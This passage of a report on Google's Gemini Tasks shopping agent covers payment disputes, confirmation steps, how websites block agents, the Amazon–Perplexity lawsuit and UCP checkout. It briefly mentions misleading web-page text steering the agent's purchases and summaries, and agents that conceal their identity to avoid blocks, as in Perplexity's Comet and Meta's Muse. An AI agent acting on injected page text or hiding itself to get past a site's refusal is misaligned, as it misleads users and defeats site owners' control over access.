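AP2 may make such disputes easier to settle by providing better evidence. If the user signed a limit of $60 and the payment was for $64, the records would show it. They would also show when the user had approved the wrong lamp, which would help the shop, since shops usually lose the money when a bank reverses a charge. Google and Mastercard have also developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, for a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorised. These records could prevent arguments about what the user agreed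 to, but they don't change the law.

The claim that banks may not cover these purchases is partly right. Customers who use an agent should still be protected against thieves and shops that don't deliver. But they can't rely on the bank to pay for the agent's poor choices, and it is unclear what would happen if the agent ignored its limits. A credit card is probably safer for a first purchase, because the user can dispute the charge before the money leaves their bank account.

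### Is the pause worth the trouble?

Confirming an order takes little time compared with returning an item. If checking a cart takes one minute, returning a wrong item takes 30, and the user notices 70% of wrong items, checking saves time on average when more than about 5% of carts are wrong. A one-minute check avoids about two minutes of returns on average if one cart in ten is wrong, but only 13 seconds if one in a hundred is, in which case the user might reasonably skip the check for cheap items.

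Gemini probably still makes enough mistakes to justify the minute a user spends on the last step. It failed 18% of the time in Visa's shopping experiment, although some of those failures may not have involved buying the wrong product.

The calculation assumes that people read what they approve. After ten correct carts in a row, many users will click "yes" on the eleventh without looking. If they notice only 20% of wrong items, a pause saves 36 seconds on average, even when one cart in ten is wrong. Asking users to approve every minor step could make this worse, because they would already be in the habit of clicking quickly when the important request arrives.

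Confirmation also limits the harm from misleading text on a web page. The user may notice a strange shop name or an inflated total, and the cap limits the loss if they don't. But if the text has misled Gemini, its summary of the order may be misleading too. For an expensive purchase, it is safer to read the order on the shop's checkout page.

The larger burden on the user is watching the agent before the last step. Peters and Schwartz both spent time watching Gemini work, partly because they were reviewing it, so ordinary users may watch less. But Google tells users to monitor tasks regularly and calls their active supervision the most important protection against risk. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that is supposed to keep working while the laptop is closed.

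Google could reduce the burden on users by asking fewer but more informative questions. A single request showing the lamp's exact model, the seller, the full price and the return deadline would be more useful than several requests for permission to continue. It would also help the user catch the mistakes that neither Google nor the bank is likely to pay for.

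## Can websites keep the agent out?

On the day Google made Gemini Tasks free, Rijo asked on the marketing news site PPC Land, "Will websites let the agent finish the job?" The Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, so Rijo thinks shops, local businesses and other site owners may increasingly deal with Gemini instead of a person. Some won't want to, and even an agent that makes no mistakes can't finish an order on a site that refuses to serve it.

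A site can put up technical barriers, forbid agents in its terms of use, or go to court. None of these reliably keeps out an agent that works in a signed-in customer's browser, though a determined shop can probably interrupt enough errands to discourage people from using it. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a shop blocked Gemini Tasks.

### How does Gemini identify itself?

The simplest barrier is robots.txt, a public text file in which a site lists the pages it doesn't want bots to open. Some bots follow it, but nothing enforces it. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that Amazon's entries against OpenAI's bots aren't legally binding, so the bots could ignore them.

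According to PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity*, Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search, always obeys robots.txt when it crawls automatically. Google's "user-triggered fetchers", which open a page because a person asked for it, ignore the file. On 20 March 2026, Google added a new fetcher, Google-Agent, to this group.

Google reasons that a visit requested by a person is more like ordinary browsing than crawling. This is fairly convincing when Gemini opens one product page for one customer, but less so when an agent opens dozens of pages in a few minutes to compare prices, because the site then gets much more traffic than one person would create.

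Every request for a web page includes a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the visitor's browser. Google publishes two such lines for its agents, one for mobile and one for desktop, and both contain the name "Google-Agent". An impostor could copy the line, so a careful site also checks the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. It can compare this address with a list that Google publishes for its agents. Google is also experimenting with a protocol called Web Bot Auth, which could let an agent identify itself with proof that is much harder to fake.

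Some of this may not apply to Gemini Tasks. In May, Google listed only Project Mariner, an experimental browsing agent, as an example of a product that uses the Google-Agent name. But Google says the name is for agents "hosted on Google infrastructure", which describes the remote browser in Gemini Tasks well.

When Gemini works in the user's own copy of Chrome, its requests come from the user's computer, and Google doesn't seem to have explained whether Gemini identifies itself to sites there. A shop might therefore see Google-Agent when a customer's laptop is closed and what looks like an ordinary Chrome visit when it is open.

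### Can a shop refuse Gemini and stay in Google Search?

Websites can probably keep the agent out. Google uses Googlebot to find pages for Search, while Google-Agent has its own name and list of addresses, so a shop can set its server to turn away Google-Agent and keep serving Googlebot. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* also distinguishes the two, noting that Googlebot visits continuously and Google-Agent visits only when a person asks.

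A shop that wants to keep the agent out but stay in Google Search has to block Google-Agent specifically. Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt may hurt the shop's position in Search and won't stop the agent. If the shop refuses every IP address that belongs to Google, it will turn away both Googlebot and the agent. Site owners can also list Google-Extended, Google's name for the Gemini apps, in robots.txt, but this is unlikely to stop an errand because Google-Agent doesn't follow the file.

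Nothing in Google's documentation connects refusing Google-Agent to a site's ranking, though Google doesn't seem to have promised that refusing it will never affect ranking. A site that refuses the agent is more likely to lose sales. If one in 20 of a shop's customers started shopping through Gemini, and the shop blocked the agent, it could lose up to 5% of its customers to competitors that let the agent in, even if it kept its place in Search.

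### Which barriers work when the customer is signed in?

Websites have stronger tools than robots.txt, but most are designed to block unknown visitors. An agent running an errand has the customer's permission and is often logged in to the customer's account, so it is much harder to block.

| Barrier | What it can stop | Its limit when the agent acts for a signed-in customer |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Crawlers that choose to obey it | Google-Agent ignores it |
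| Refusing Google-Agent by name and address | Gemini's remote browser, if it uses that name | Probably doesn't affect Gemini in the customer's own Chrome |
| Bot detection, which looks for signs of automated browsing | Many agents, especially those that connect from a data centre | Can miss an agent in an ordinary browser, and can block real customers |
| Human-verification test, such as picking out the pictures of buses | An agent working alone | Shows that a person is present, not who will click next |
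| Login check | Anyone without the password | The customer has already signed in |
| Fresh code sent to the customer's phone | A purchase while the customer is away | Delays a purchase that the customer wants to make |

The last barrier is probably the most effective at checkout, because the customer must be involved at the moment of payment. But it is meant to confirm that the customer agrees rather than to exclude agents, so it fits quite well with Gemini's usual requests for approval.

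Bot detection can exclude agents, but its mistakes cost sales. Suppose a shop gets a million visits, 20,000 of them from agents. If its software catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it will block 18,000 agents and 9,800 people. More than a third of those blocked would be ordinary customers, some of whom will buy elsewhere.

Amazon's experience suggests that where an agent runs affects whether a website can keep it out. In August 2025, Amazon blocked Comet, the startup Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant. Comet runs on the user's own computer. According to Amazon's complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity restored Comet's access within 24 hours by releasing an update.

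Amazon then blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, on 20 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse users began to see a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Detection may have been easier because Muse runs on Meta's computers, but Amazon had also had another year to improve its methods.

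If these two cases are typical, a shop would find it easier to stop Gemini Tasks when it uses a remote browser than when it works through Gemini in Chrome.

### What can terms of use prevent?

Amazon's pop-up told Muse users that the agent's continued access violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Contract terms like these can't block an agent's clicks, but they can give a shop grounds to cancel the order, close the account or sue.

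eBay's rules are among the clearest. Its user agreement, in the version that took effect on 20 February 2026, forbids buy-for-me agents and bots that run on language models unless eBay has given permission. It also forbids any automated process that tries to place an order without human review.

In July 2025, Shopify, whose software runs the checkout at many online shops, added a similar rule to its shops' standard robots.txt file. The rule prohibits buy-for-me agents and any automated process that completes a payment without a final review step. Either company may have changed its wording since, and some shops now invite agents to use an approved checkout.

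Gemini is designed to ask before it buys, so Google could argue that a person reviews every order. That argument is reasonably strong against the parts of the two rules that mention review, but weaker against eBay's ban on buy-for-me agents, which seems to apply even if the user checks the order carefully. It is also unclear whether approving a summary in Google's app counts as a review, or whether the user must see the shop's own checkout page.

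The customer carries most of the risk under rules like these because the account is theirs. A shop is unlikely to sue someone over a phone charger, but it could suspend an account that holds years of order history, a gift-card balance and a paid membership. Losing those would far outweigh what the customer saved by handing off the errand.

A shop's terms of use are harder to enforce against the company that makes the agent, which may never have agreed to them. The shop might have to show that the company used its own account, or that it wrongly encouraged customers to break their agreements. That is partly why Amazon started with hacking law when it sued Perplexity.

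### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon had asked Perplexity several times to keep Comet's assistant out of its shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of taking "affirmative steps to conceal its agentic activities". It sued on 4 November and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), accused Perplexity of computer fraud.

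The main law in the case is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking. To win under it, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also relied on a similar California law.

Amazon won the first ruling. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She relied on an older case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. In effect, a customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had refused access.

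The judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues. It required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data they had collected. But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, had paused the order before it took effect.

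On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Their decision depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describe in some detail:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
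2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, for example to open a particular product.
4. The assistant carries out the instructions in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers aren't passive if they direct every step, but the judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions isn't the same as entering Amazon's system. They also held that the assistant couldn't be the intruder because it is "a tool, not a person".

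The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law too, and courts generally read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the law, customers who asked it to shop might have committed a crime by helping. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying the injunction "would impair consumer choice".

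FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit isn't over, because the appeal concerned only the temporary order. On 21 September, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law, Constantin reports. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about whether those servers contact Amazon's, it challenges the fact that Perplexity's victory depended on. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the new complaint.

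### Would the ruling protect Gemini?

The ruling would probably protect Gemini in Chrome better than Gemini in the remote browser. In Chrome, the user's computer requests the shop's pages, much as it does with Comet, but Google's machines contact the shop directly with the remote browser.

Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, similarly concludes that companies that make agents should avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit. Google couldn't rely on the fact that settled the Perplexity appeal, but it would still have an argument, because a user starts the errand and approves its important steps.

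The judges considered two laws, one agent and the evidence available at an early stage of the case, so Rijo's summary that sites now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar" goes too far. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but quotes the court's warning: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the decision, and neither do courts in the other countries where Gemini Tasks is available.

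The judges also wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, suggests that if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might have a claim against the user. He thinks it would be bad if people had to research whether they are allowed to visit each website, but he also sees why the law might support a shop that has clearly refused agents.

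Goldman compares the case to one from 2007, in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. The brokers seem to have operated the software themselves, but RMG still lost on several legal theories. Amazon could likewise beat Perplexity on other legal grounds, and a shop could try the same arguments against Google.

### Why do shops object?

Amazon's most persuasive complaint is about security. When software signs in to an account and buys something, the shop needs to know whether the software is acting for the customer or a thief, which is easier to tell if the agent identifies itself. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon argued that transparency lets a site monitor agents, protect private data and restrict behaviour that harms customers.

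Amazon also says that Muse seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without reading. Both claims may be true if Amazon objects to Meta storing the details at all. Perplexity instead answered that login details stay on the user's device, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

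Agents can also increase the load on a site's servers without buying anything. If Gemini checks the price of an eye cream every day for a month, the shop handles 30 visits for one possible sale. That is trivial for one customer but could become expensive with millions. Neither Amazon's public statements about Muse nor its letter to Perplexity seems to include a figure for this cost.

Advertising revenue is easier to estimate. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), citing Forbes, puts Amazon's at $68 billion last year, around 10% of its total revenue. Much of this comes from sellers who pay for a better position on the page. They will pay less if the visitor is an agent that compares specifications and can't make an impulse purchase. Perplexity wrote that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads".

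Shops also want to keep their relationship with the customer. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls this relationship. Amazon says agents bypass its personalised pages and may show people products without considering their shopping history. This is a disadvantage for some customers, but others may prefer an assistant that doesn't work for the shop.

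Agent makers reply that customers may choose their own helper. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court and argues that the user operates the tool, not the company that made it. On this view, a shop that serves a customer who clicks by hand has no good reason to refuse the same customer using an assistant.

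Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because a delivery app puts the restaurant's menu in its own shop, while Gemini uses one customer's account to place one order. Using Gemini is more like asking a friend to order for you, although Google, which makes Gemini, has its own advertising and shopping business.

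Amazon also has an interest in the question, because its "Buy For Me" tool lets people shop from other brands inside Amazon's app. If shops should be free to refuse Google's agent, the same rule should apply to brands that don't want Amazon's.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is much easier to defend than a ban, because it doesn't burden customers and it helps shops catch thieves. But an agent that identifies itself is also the easiest to block, so companies have little reason to identify their agents if shops respond by blocking them all. Google already accepts this risk for the agents it hosts.

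### Has any site blocked Gemini?

The closest thing to a report of a website blocking the agent is TechSpot's article of 25 September, which states that Amazon is "actively working to block" agents from Google and OpenAI. The article doesn't name a source or describe a blocked errand. Its claim may refer partly to robots.txt. Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reported in August 2025 that Amazon had updated its robots.txt file to disallow bots from Google. That was before Google-Agent existed, and an analyst quoted by Digiday thought Amazon wanted to stop companies from training models on its data.

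The reviewers' tests, however, suggest that websites don't always block the agent. Schwartz reported no blocks when Gemini used Amazon and three other large shops for the television errand. The museum and library sites in the same article seem to have let it in too.

These results are encouraging but limited. Gemini was working in Chrome, where sites have the most trouble recognising it, and the test was several weeks before Amazon blocked Muse. Schwartz also stopped before payment, the stage at which a shop has the most reason to check who is buying. Nobody seems to have measured how often sites block Gemini, so the rate could have risen sharply since the summer without any reviewer noticing.

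A useful test would repeat the television errand at the same four shops, once in Chrome and once in the remote browser, and record the exact message if Gemini stops. A pop-up about the shop's terms is a block, but a human-verification test may be a routine check that people see too. If the shop shows no message and Gemini asks the user to take over, Google may have designed it to stop there. Trying the same step by hand would show whether the shop's website is broken.

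## Which shops let the agent check out, and on what terms?

Target, Walmart and a fairly small number of other shops let people buy their products inside Gemini. They use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format that lets shops offer their products and checkout to AI agents. Services such as Instacart and OpenTable have their own connections to Gemini. An agreement makes a shop much less likely to block Gemini, but the user usually still has to make the last click to complete a purchase.

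### How does UCP work?

Without a common format, every shop needs a separate connection to every AI service. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of 50 AI services and 50 retailers, which would need 2,500 connections. With UCP, each builds one, for a total of 100.

Rijo and the Universal Commerce Protocol's specification describe a purchase roughly like this:

1. The shop publishes a small file, called a profile, at a fixed address on its website. It lists what the shop's system can do, such as fill a cart or take an order, and which payment services it accepts.
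2. The agent sends a link to its own profile. The shop's system compares the two and uses only the features that both support.
3. The agent opens a checkout session with a list of products. The shop's system returns the price and a list of anything missing, such as an address.
4. The agent supplies the missing details, and the shop updates the total. In Google's demonstration, a $35 bouquet costs $31.50 after a discount code.
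5. The shop marks the order as ready, or sends the buyer to its own page.
6. After the user approves, the shop takes the payment and emails a confirmation.

The shop remains the seller throughout, so it is responsible for the order and customer support.

As with a connected app, the agent doesn't have to navigate a website, but a purchase can still fail. Google's *Native checkout* says a shop's system should be available at least 95% of the time for each of the three main requests. If a shop just met that target and the failures were independent, about 14% of purchases would have at least one failed request, though many would presumably succeed on a second try.

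In Google's version, the agent builds the order and then hands over to a Google payment screen, where the user checks the details and presses "Pay with GPay". Under the standard applied to the reviewers' tests, that errand counts as handed back ready for approval, even though the user has very little left to do.

UCP requires a person to finalise the order unless the system supports AP2's signed approvals, according to Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*. Gemini Tasks pays through AP2, so it could in principle place a UCP order itself once the user agrees. But Google's guides for shops describe UCP purchases in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, and don't seem to mention Task mode.

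### When does the shop send the buyer to its own page?

A shop can require the buyer to visit its own page for two main reasons. It may need information that its system can't collect from an agent, such as a choice of delivery window, or it may want a person to review an order that is already complete. The specification's example of the second is a shop that requires extra verification for orders over $500. In both cases, the shop provides a link that should keep the order intact. Because the shop chooses to require the visit, a tester shouldn't count it against Gemini's abilities.

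A checkout session expires after six hours unless the shop sets a different limit. If Gemini prepares an order at 11 pm and the user doesn't look at it until 7 am, Gemini may have to start a new session, and the price may have changed.

Some products aren't eligible for checkout on Google. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* excludes alcohol, medicines, subscriptions, pre-orders, personalised gifts, used goods and anything that needs special delivery, which might include a large television. Google also excludes final-sale items, so users who approve the wrong item should at least be able to return it.

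A shop that doesn't want to take payments inside Google can choose cart transfer instead. Google's *Cart API* describes a one-way transfer of the user's cart to the shop's website, where the user pays. Once a shop supports cart transfer, all its products are included unless it removes them, whereas it has to mark each product it wants to sell through Google's own checkout. SALT.agency's *The Non-Technical Marketer & SEO Overview to Google’s Universal Commerce Protocol* describes a third option, in which the shop's own checkout page appears inside Google. This suits products with complicated choices, such as custom-built PCs.

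### Which shops take part?

Many companies have helped write UCP or endorsed it without selling anything through it. The table separates them from the shops reported to be live as of early December 2026.

| Shop or platform | Status | What is known about checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Target and Walmart | Live in the US | Started checkout in Gemini and AI Mode in January |
| Nike, Sephora, Ulta Beauty and Wayfair | Live in the US | Part of Google's Universal Cart; payment on Google or on the shop's site |
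| lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart and Simons | Live in Canada | Payment in Gemini or AI Mode with Google Pay |
| Shopify sellers | Some live in the US and Canada | Varies by shop |
| Etsy | Helped to develop UCP | Not named in the October launch |
| Best Buy, The Home Depot, Macy's and Zalando | Endorsed UCP in January | No launch reported |
| Amazon | Joined UCP's Tech Council in April | No launch reported |

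The US list comes mainly from *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026). Universal Cart arrived on 15 October and holds products from several retailers. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) explains that shoppers either check out inside it or continue on the store's site, but the launch coverage doesn't make clear which named shops offer which option. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reported the Canadian shops on 4 November. Google plans to add Australia and later the UK.

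The total number of participating shops is unclear. Rijo's explainer put the number of adopting sites at 26 in early September. But Shopify announced in March that millions of its merchants could sell inside AI chats, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). The two figures may measure different things, because Shopify's merchants were keeping checkout on their own sites.

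Rijo (2026) reports in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that US shops must build the connection, fill in a form and wait for Google to select them before they can use Google's checkout. Google hasn't said how many shops it has accepted.

Of the four shops in Schwartz's television test, only Walmart is on the list of live shops. Amazon and Best Buy have supported UCP in other ways, and Costco isn't among the named partners, so Gemini would still need to use the browser to compare all four.

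### What can the connected apps do?

This summer, Google announced in *Gemini Spark updates* several connected apps that would let users order their weekly groceries through Instacart, reserve a restaurant table through OpenTable and book an apartment tour through Zillow.

The Instacart promise is slightly overstated, because the link normally only fills the cart. Kundu explains in *Instacart Brings Agentic Grocery Shopping to Gemini* that users build the cart in Gemini and then go to Instacart to place the order. Mistry and Araújo describe the same arrangement for AI Mode in *Connect more of your apps to Search*.

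Gemini seems to get further with bookings than with purchases, probably because bookings often need no payment. Google's *Find rental properties & book tours on Zillow with Gemini Apps* lists tour booking as a feature for adults in the US who use the app in English. Nobody outside Google seems to have published a test of the OpenTable or Zillow integration in Tasks.

| App | Works with Tasks? | What Gemini can do | Who completes it? |
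|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Since 1 July | Fill a grocery cart | The user, on Instacart |
| OpenTable | Since 1 July | Reserve a table | Gemini, by Google's account |
| Zillow | Since 7 July | Find rentals and book tours | Gemini, by Google's account |
| Ticketmaster | Unclear | Search for event tickets | Probably the user |
| Viator, Zocdoc and Thumbtack | Unclear | Help with travel, doctors' appointments and tradespeople | Unclear |

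The last two rows are uncertain because an app that works in Gemini's ordinary chat may not work in Task mode. In August, PPC Land found that only ten of the two dozen or more entries in Google's table of connected apps supported Spark.

Zapier says people can buy concert tickets through Ticketmaster's app, one of the later additions, but Lowe (2026), in *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services*, promised only that users could search for them. Lowe works on the Gemini app at Google, so the narrower description is probably safer to rely on. Lowe also announced OpenTable for the UK, where Gemini Tasks isn't available yet.

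### What happened to ChatGPT's Instant Checkout?

OpenAI tried selling inside a chatbot before Google launched UCP, with poor results. In September 2025, it launched Instant Checkout, which let US users buy products without leaving the chat (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*). Two weeks later, Walmart announced that it would join, promising that customers could "simply chat and buy" (Walmart, 2025).

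Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November. Search Engine Land's *Walmart* reports that shoppers bought a third as often inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website.

Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, blamed the one-item checkout. Customers worried that they would "receive five boxes" instead of one, and many already had other things in their Walmart cart, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026).

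The comparison isn't entirely fair to ChatGPT, because people who click through to a shop are probably keener to buy. Suppose 1,000 people see a product in a chat. If 1% buy it there, the shop gets ten orders. If 200 click through instead and 3% of those buy, it gets only six, despite the higher conversion rate. But Walmart knew its total sales and still dropped Instant Checkout, which suggests the feature was disappointing.

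Other figures support that reading. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the buy button's conversion rate below 1%, against an industry average of 3–4%. According to The Keyword, only around 12 merchants ever went live, and shoppers tended to prefer sites that already had their account and payment details.

OpenAI abandoned checkout inside ChatGPT in March 2026, admitting that the feature wasn't flexible enough, MediaPost reported. ChatGPT now helps people find products and generally lets retailers run their own checkouts. Walmart decided to put its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Paypers. Gap was still trying checkout inside a chat.

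Google has fixed some of these problems. UCP now allows several products from one shop in one order, and Google Pay already has many users' card details. But Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* still listed account linking as "coming soon" in early December, so shoppers may not get their loyalty benefits. Neither Google nor any retailer seems to have published a conversion rate for purchases in Gemini.

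### Why would a shop join or refuse?

The main attraction for shops of letting the agent check out is extra sales. Jarboe (2026) reports in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* that orders from AI shopping have grown 15-fold on Shopify. With that growth, a shop that used to get one order in 1,000 from AI shopping would still get only about 15 in 1,000, and some of those customers would have bought from the shop anyway.

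That matters if the AI company charges a fee. OpenAI asked merchants for a "small fee", according to Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*, while Google doesn't seem to have published a commission for UCP orders. Suppose a shop makes $10 on a $55 lamp and pays a 2% fee, or $1.10. It earns more overall if more than about one in nine of these sales wouldn't have happened otherwise.

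The shop also pays for mistakes, since it handles the returns. If agents choose the wrong product more often than people do, customers will return some of the extra orders. Jarboe adds that tests by the company QAwerk found that checkouts, product data and refunds weren't ready for agents.

Customer data is a stronger reason for shops to hesitate. SALT.agency notes that UCP purchases are guest checkouts by default, so the buyer may never create an account with the shop. Google initially sends the shop only the buyer's city, state and postcode, which isn't enough to email a reminder to someone who gives up before paying. MediaPost also expects Universal Cart to change how advertisers pursue people who abandon their carts (*Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace*, 2026).

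Shops may lose add-on sales too. A shop can suggest a cable to someone who buys a charger on its website, but has less chance to do so on Google's payment screen. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* promises that the cart will flag incompatible products and suggest alternatives, which could come from a competing shop.

The biggest long-term worry for retailers is dependence on Google. The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* argues that Google could gain data and influence at every step of a purchase. Constantin reports that the European Commission fined Google €460 million in July for favouring its own services in shopping, hotel and other search results, so they have some reason to be wary.

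UCP reduces this dependence a little because it is an open standard. In theory, a shop can leave Google's programme and reuse its connection with other agents. For now, Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration*, which lets shops on Salesforce's software join, names Google as its first live platform.

Walmart already has a popular website and app, so it can be choosy. A small shop that few people visit directly has more to gain from appearing in Gemini and fewer repeat customers to lose.

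### The same groceries by three routes

Suppose a user wants ten grocery items and a bottle of wine on Friday evening. Gemini could use Instacart's connected app, a grocer that supports UCP, or the website of a supermarket that has no agreement with Google. With any of these, it may first have to ask the user about brands or sizes.

| Stage | Instacart app | UCP | Browser route |
|---|---|---|---|
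| Get access | Stops if the user hasn't connected an account | Stops if the grocer doesn't take part | May stop at a sign-in page or a block |
| Find and choose | Searches for products on Instacart | Can't include the wine in a Google checkout | Searches the website item by item |
| Prepare | Fills the cart | May send the user to the grocer's page to pick a delivery time | May add the wrong item or get stuck on the form |
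| Commit | User places the order on Instacart | User presses the pay button on Google's screen | Gemini orders after approval, or asks the user to do it |
| Check | User checks the order on Instacart | Grocer must email a confirmation | User looks for an order number or email |

The browser route gives Gemini the most chances to make a mistake. If Gemini has to search for each of the 11 products and add it to the cart, it needs 22 steps. At 98% accuracy per step, it would fill the cart correctly only about 64% of the time if it corrected no mistakes. With UCP, Gemini can send the whole list in one request and the shop's system reports anything that is out of stock, although Gemini can still choose the wrong product, such as the wrong yoghurt, on any route.

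The browser is also the only one of the three routes where Google's instructions clearly allow Gemini to place the order itself. This is a small advantage for groceries, because pressing the order button on Instacart takes a few seconds, while correcting a half-filled cart could take longer than shopping by hand. A user who has an Instacart account should probably try the app first.
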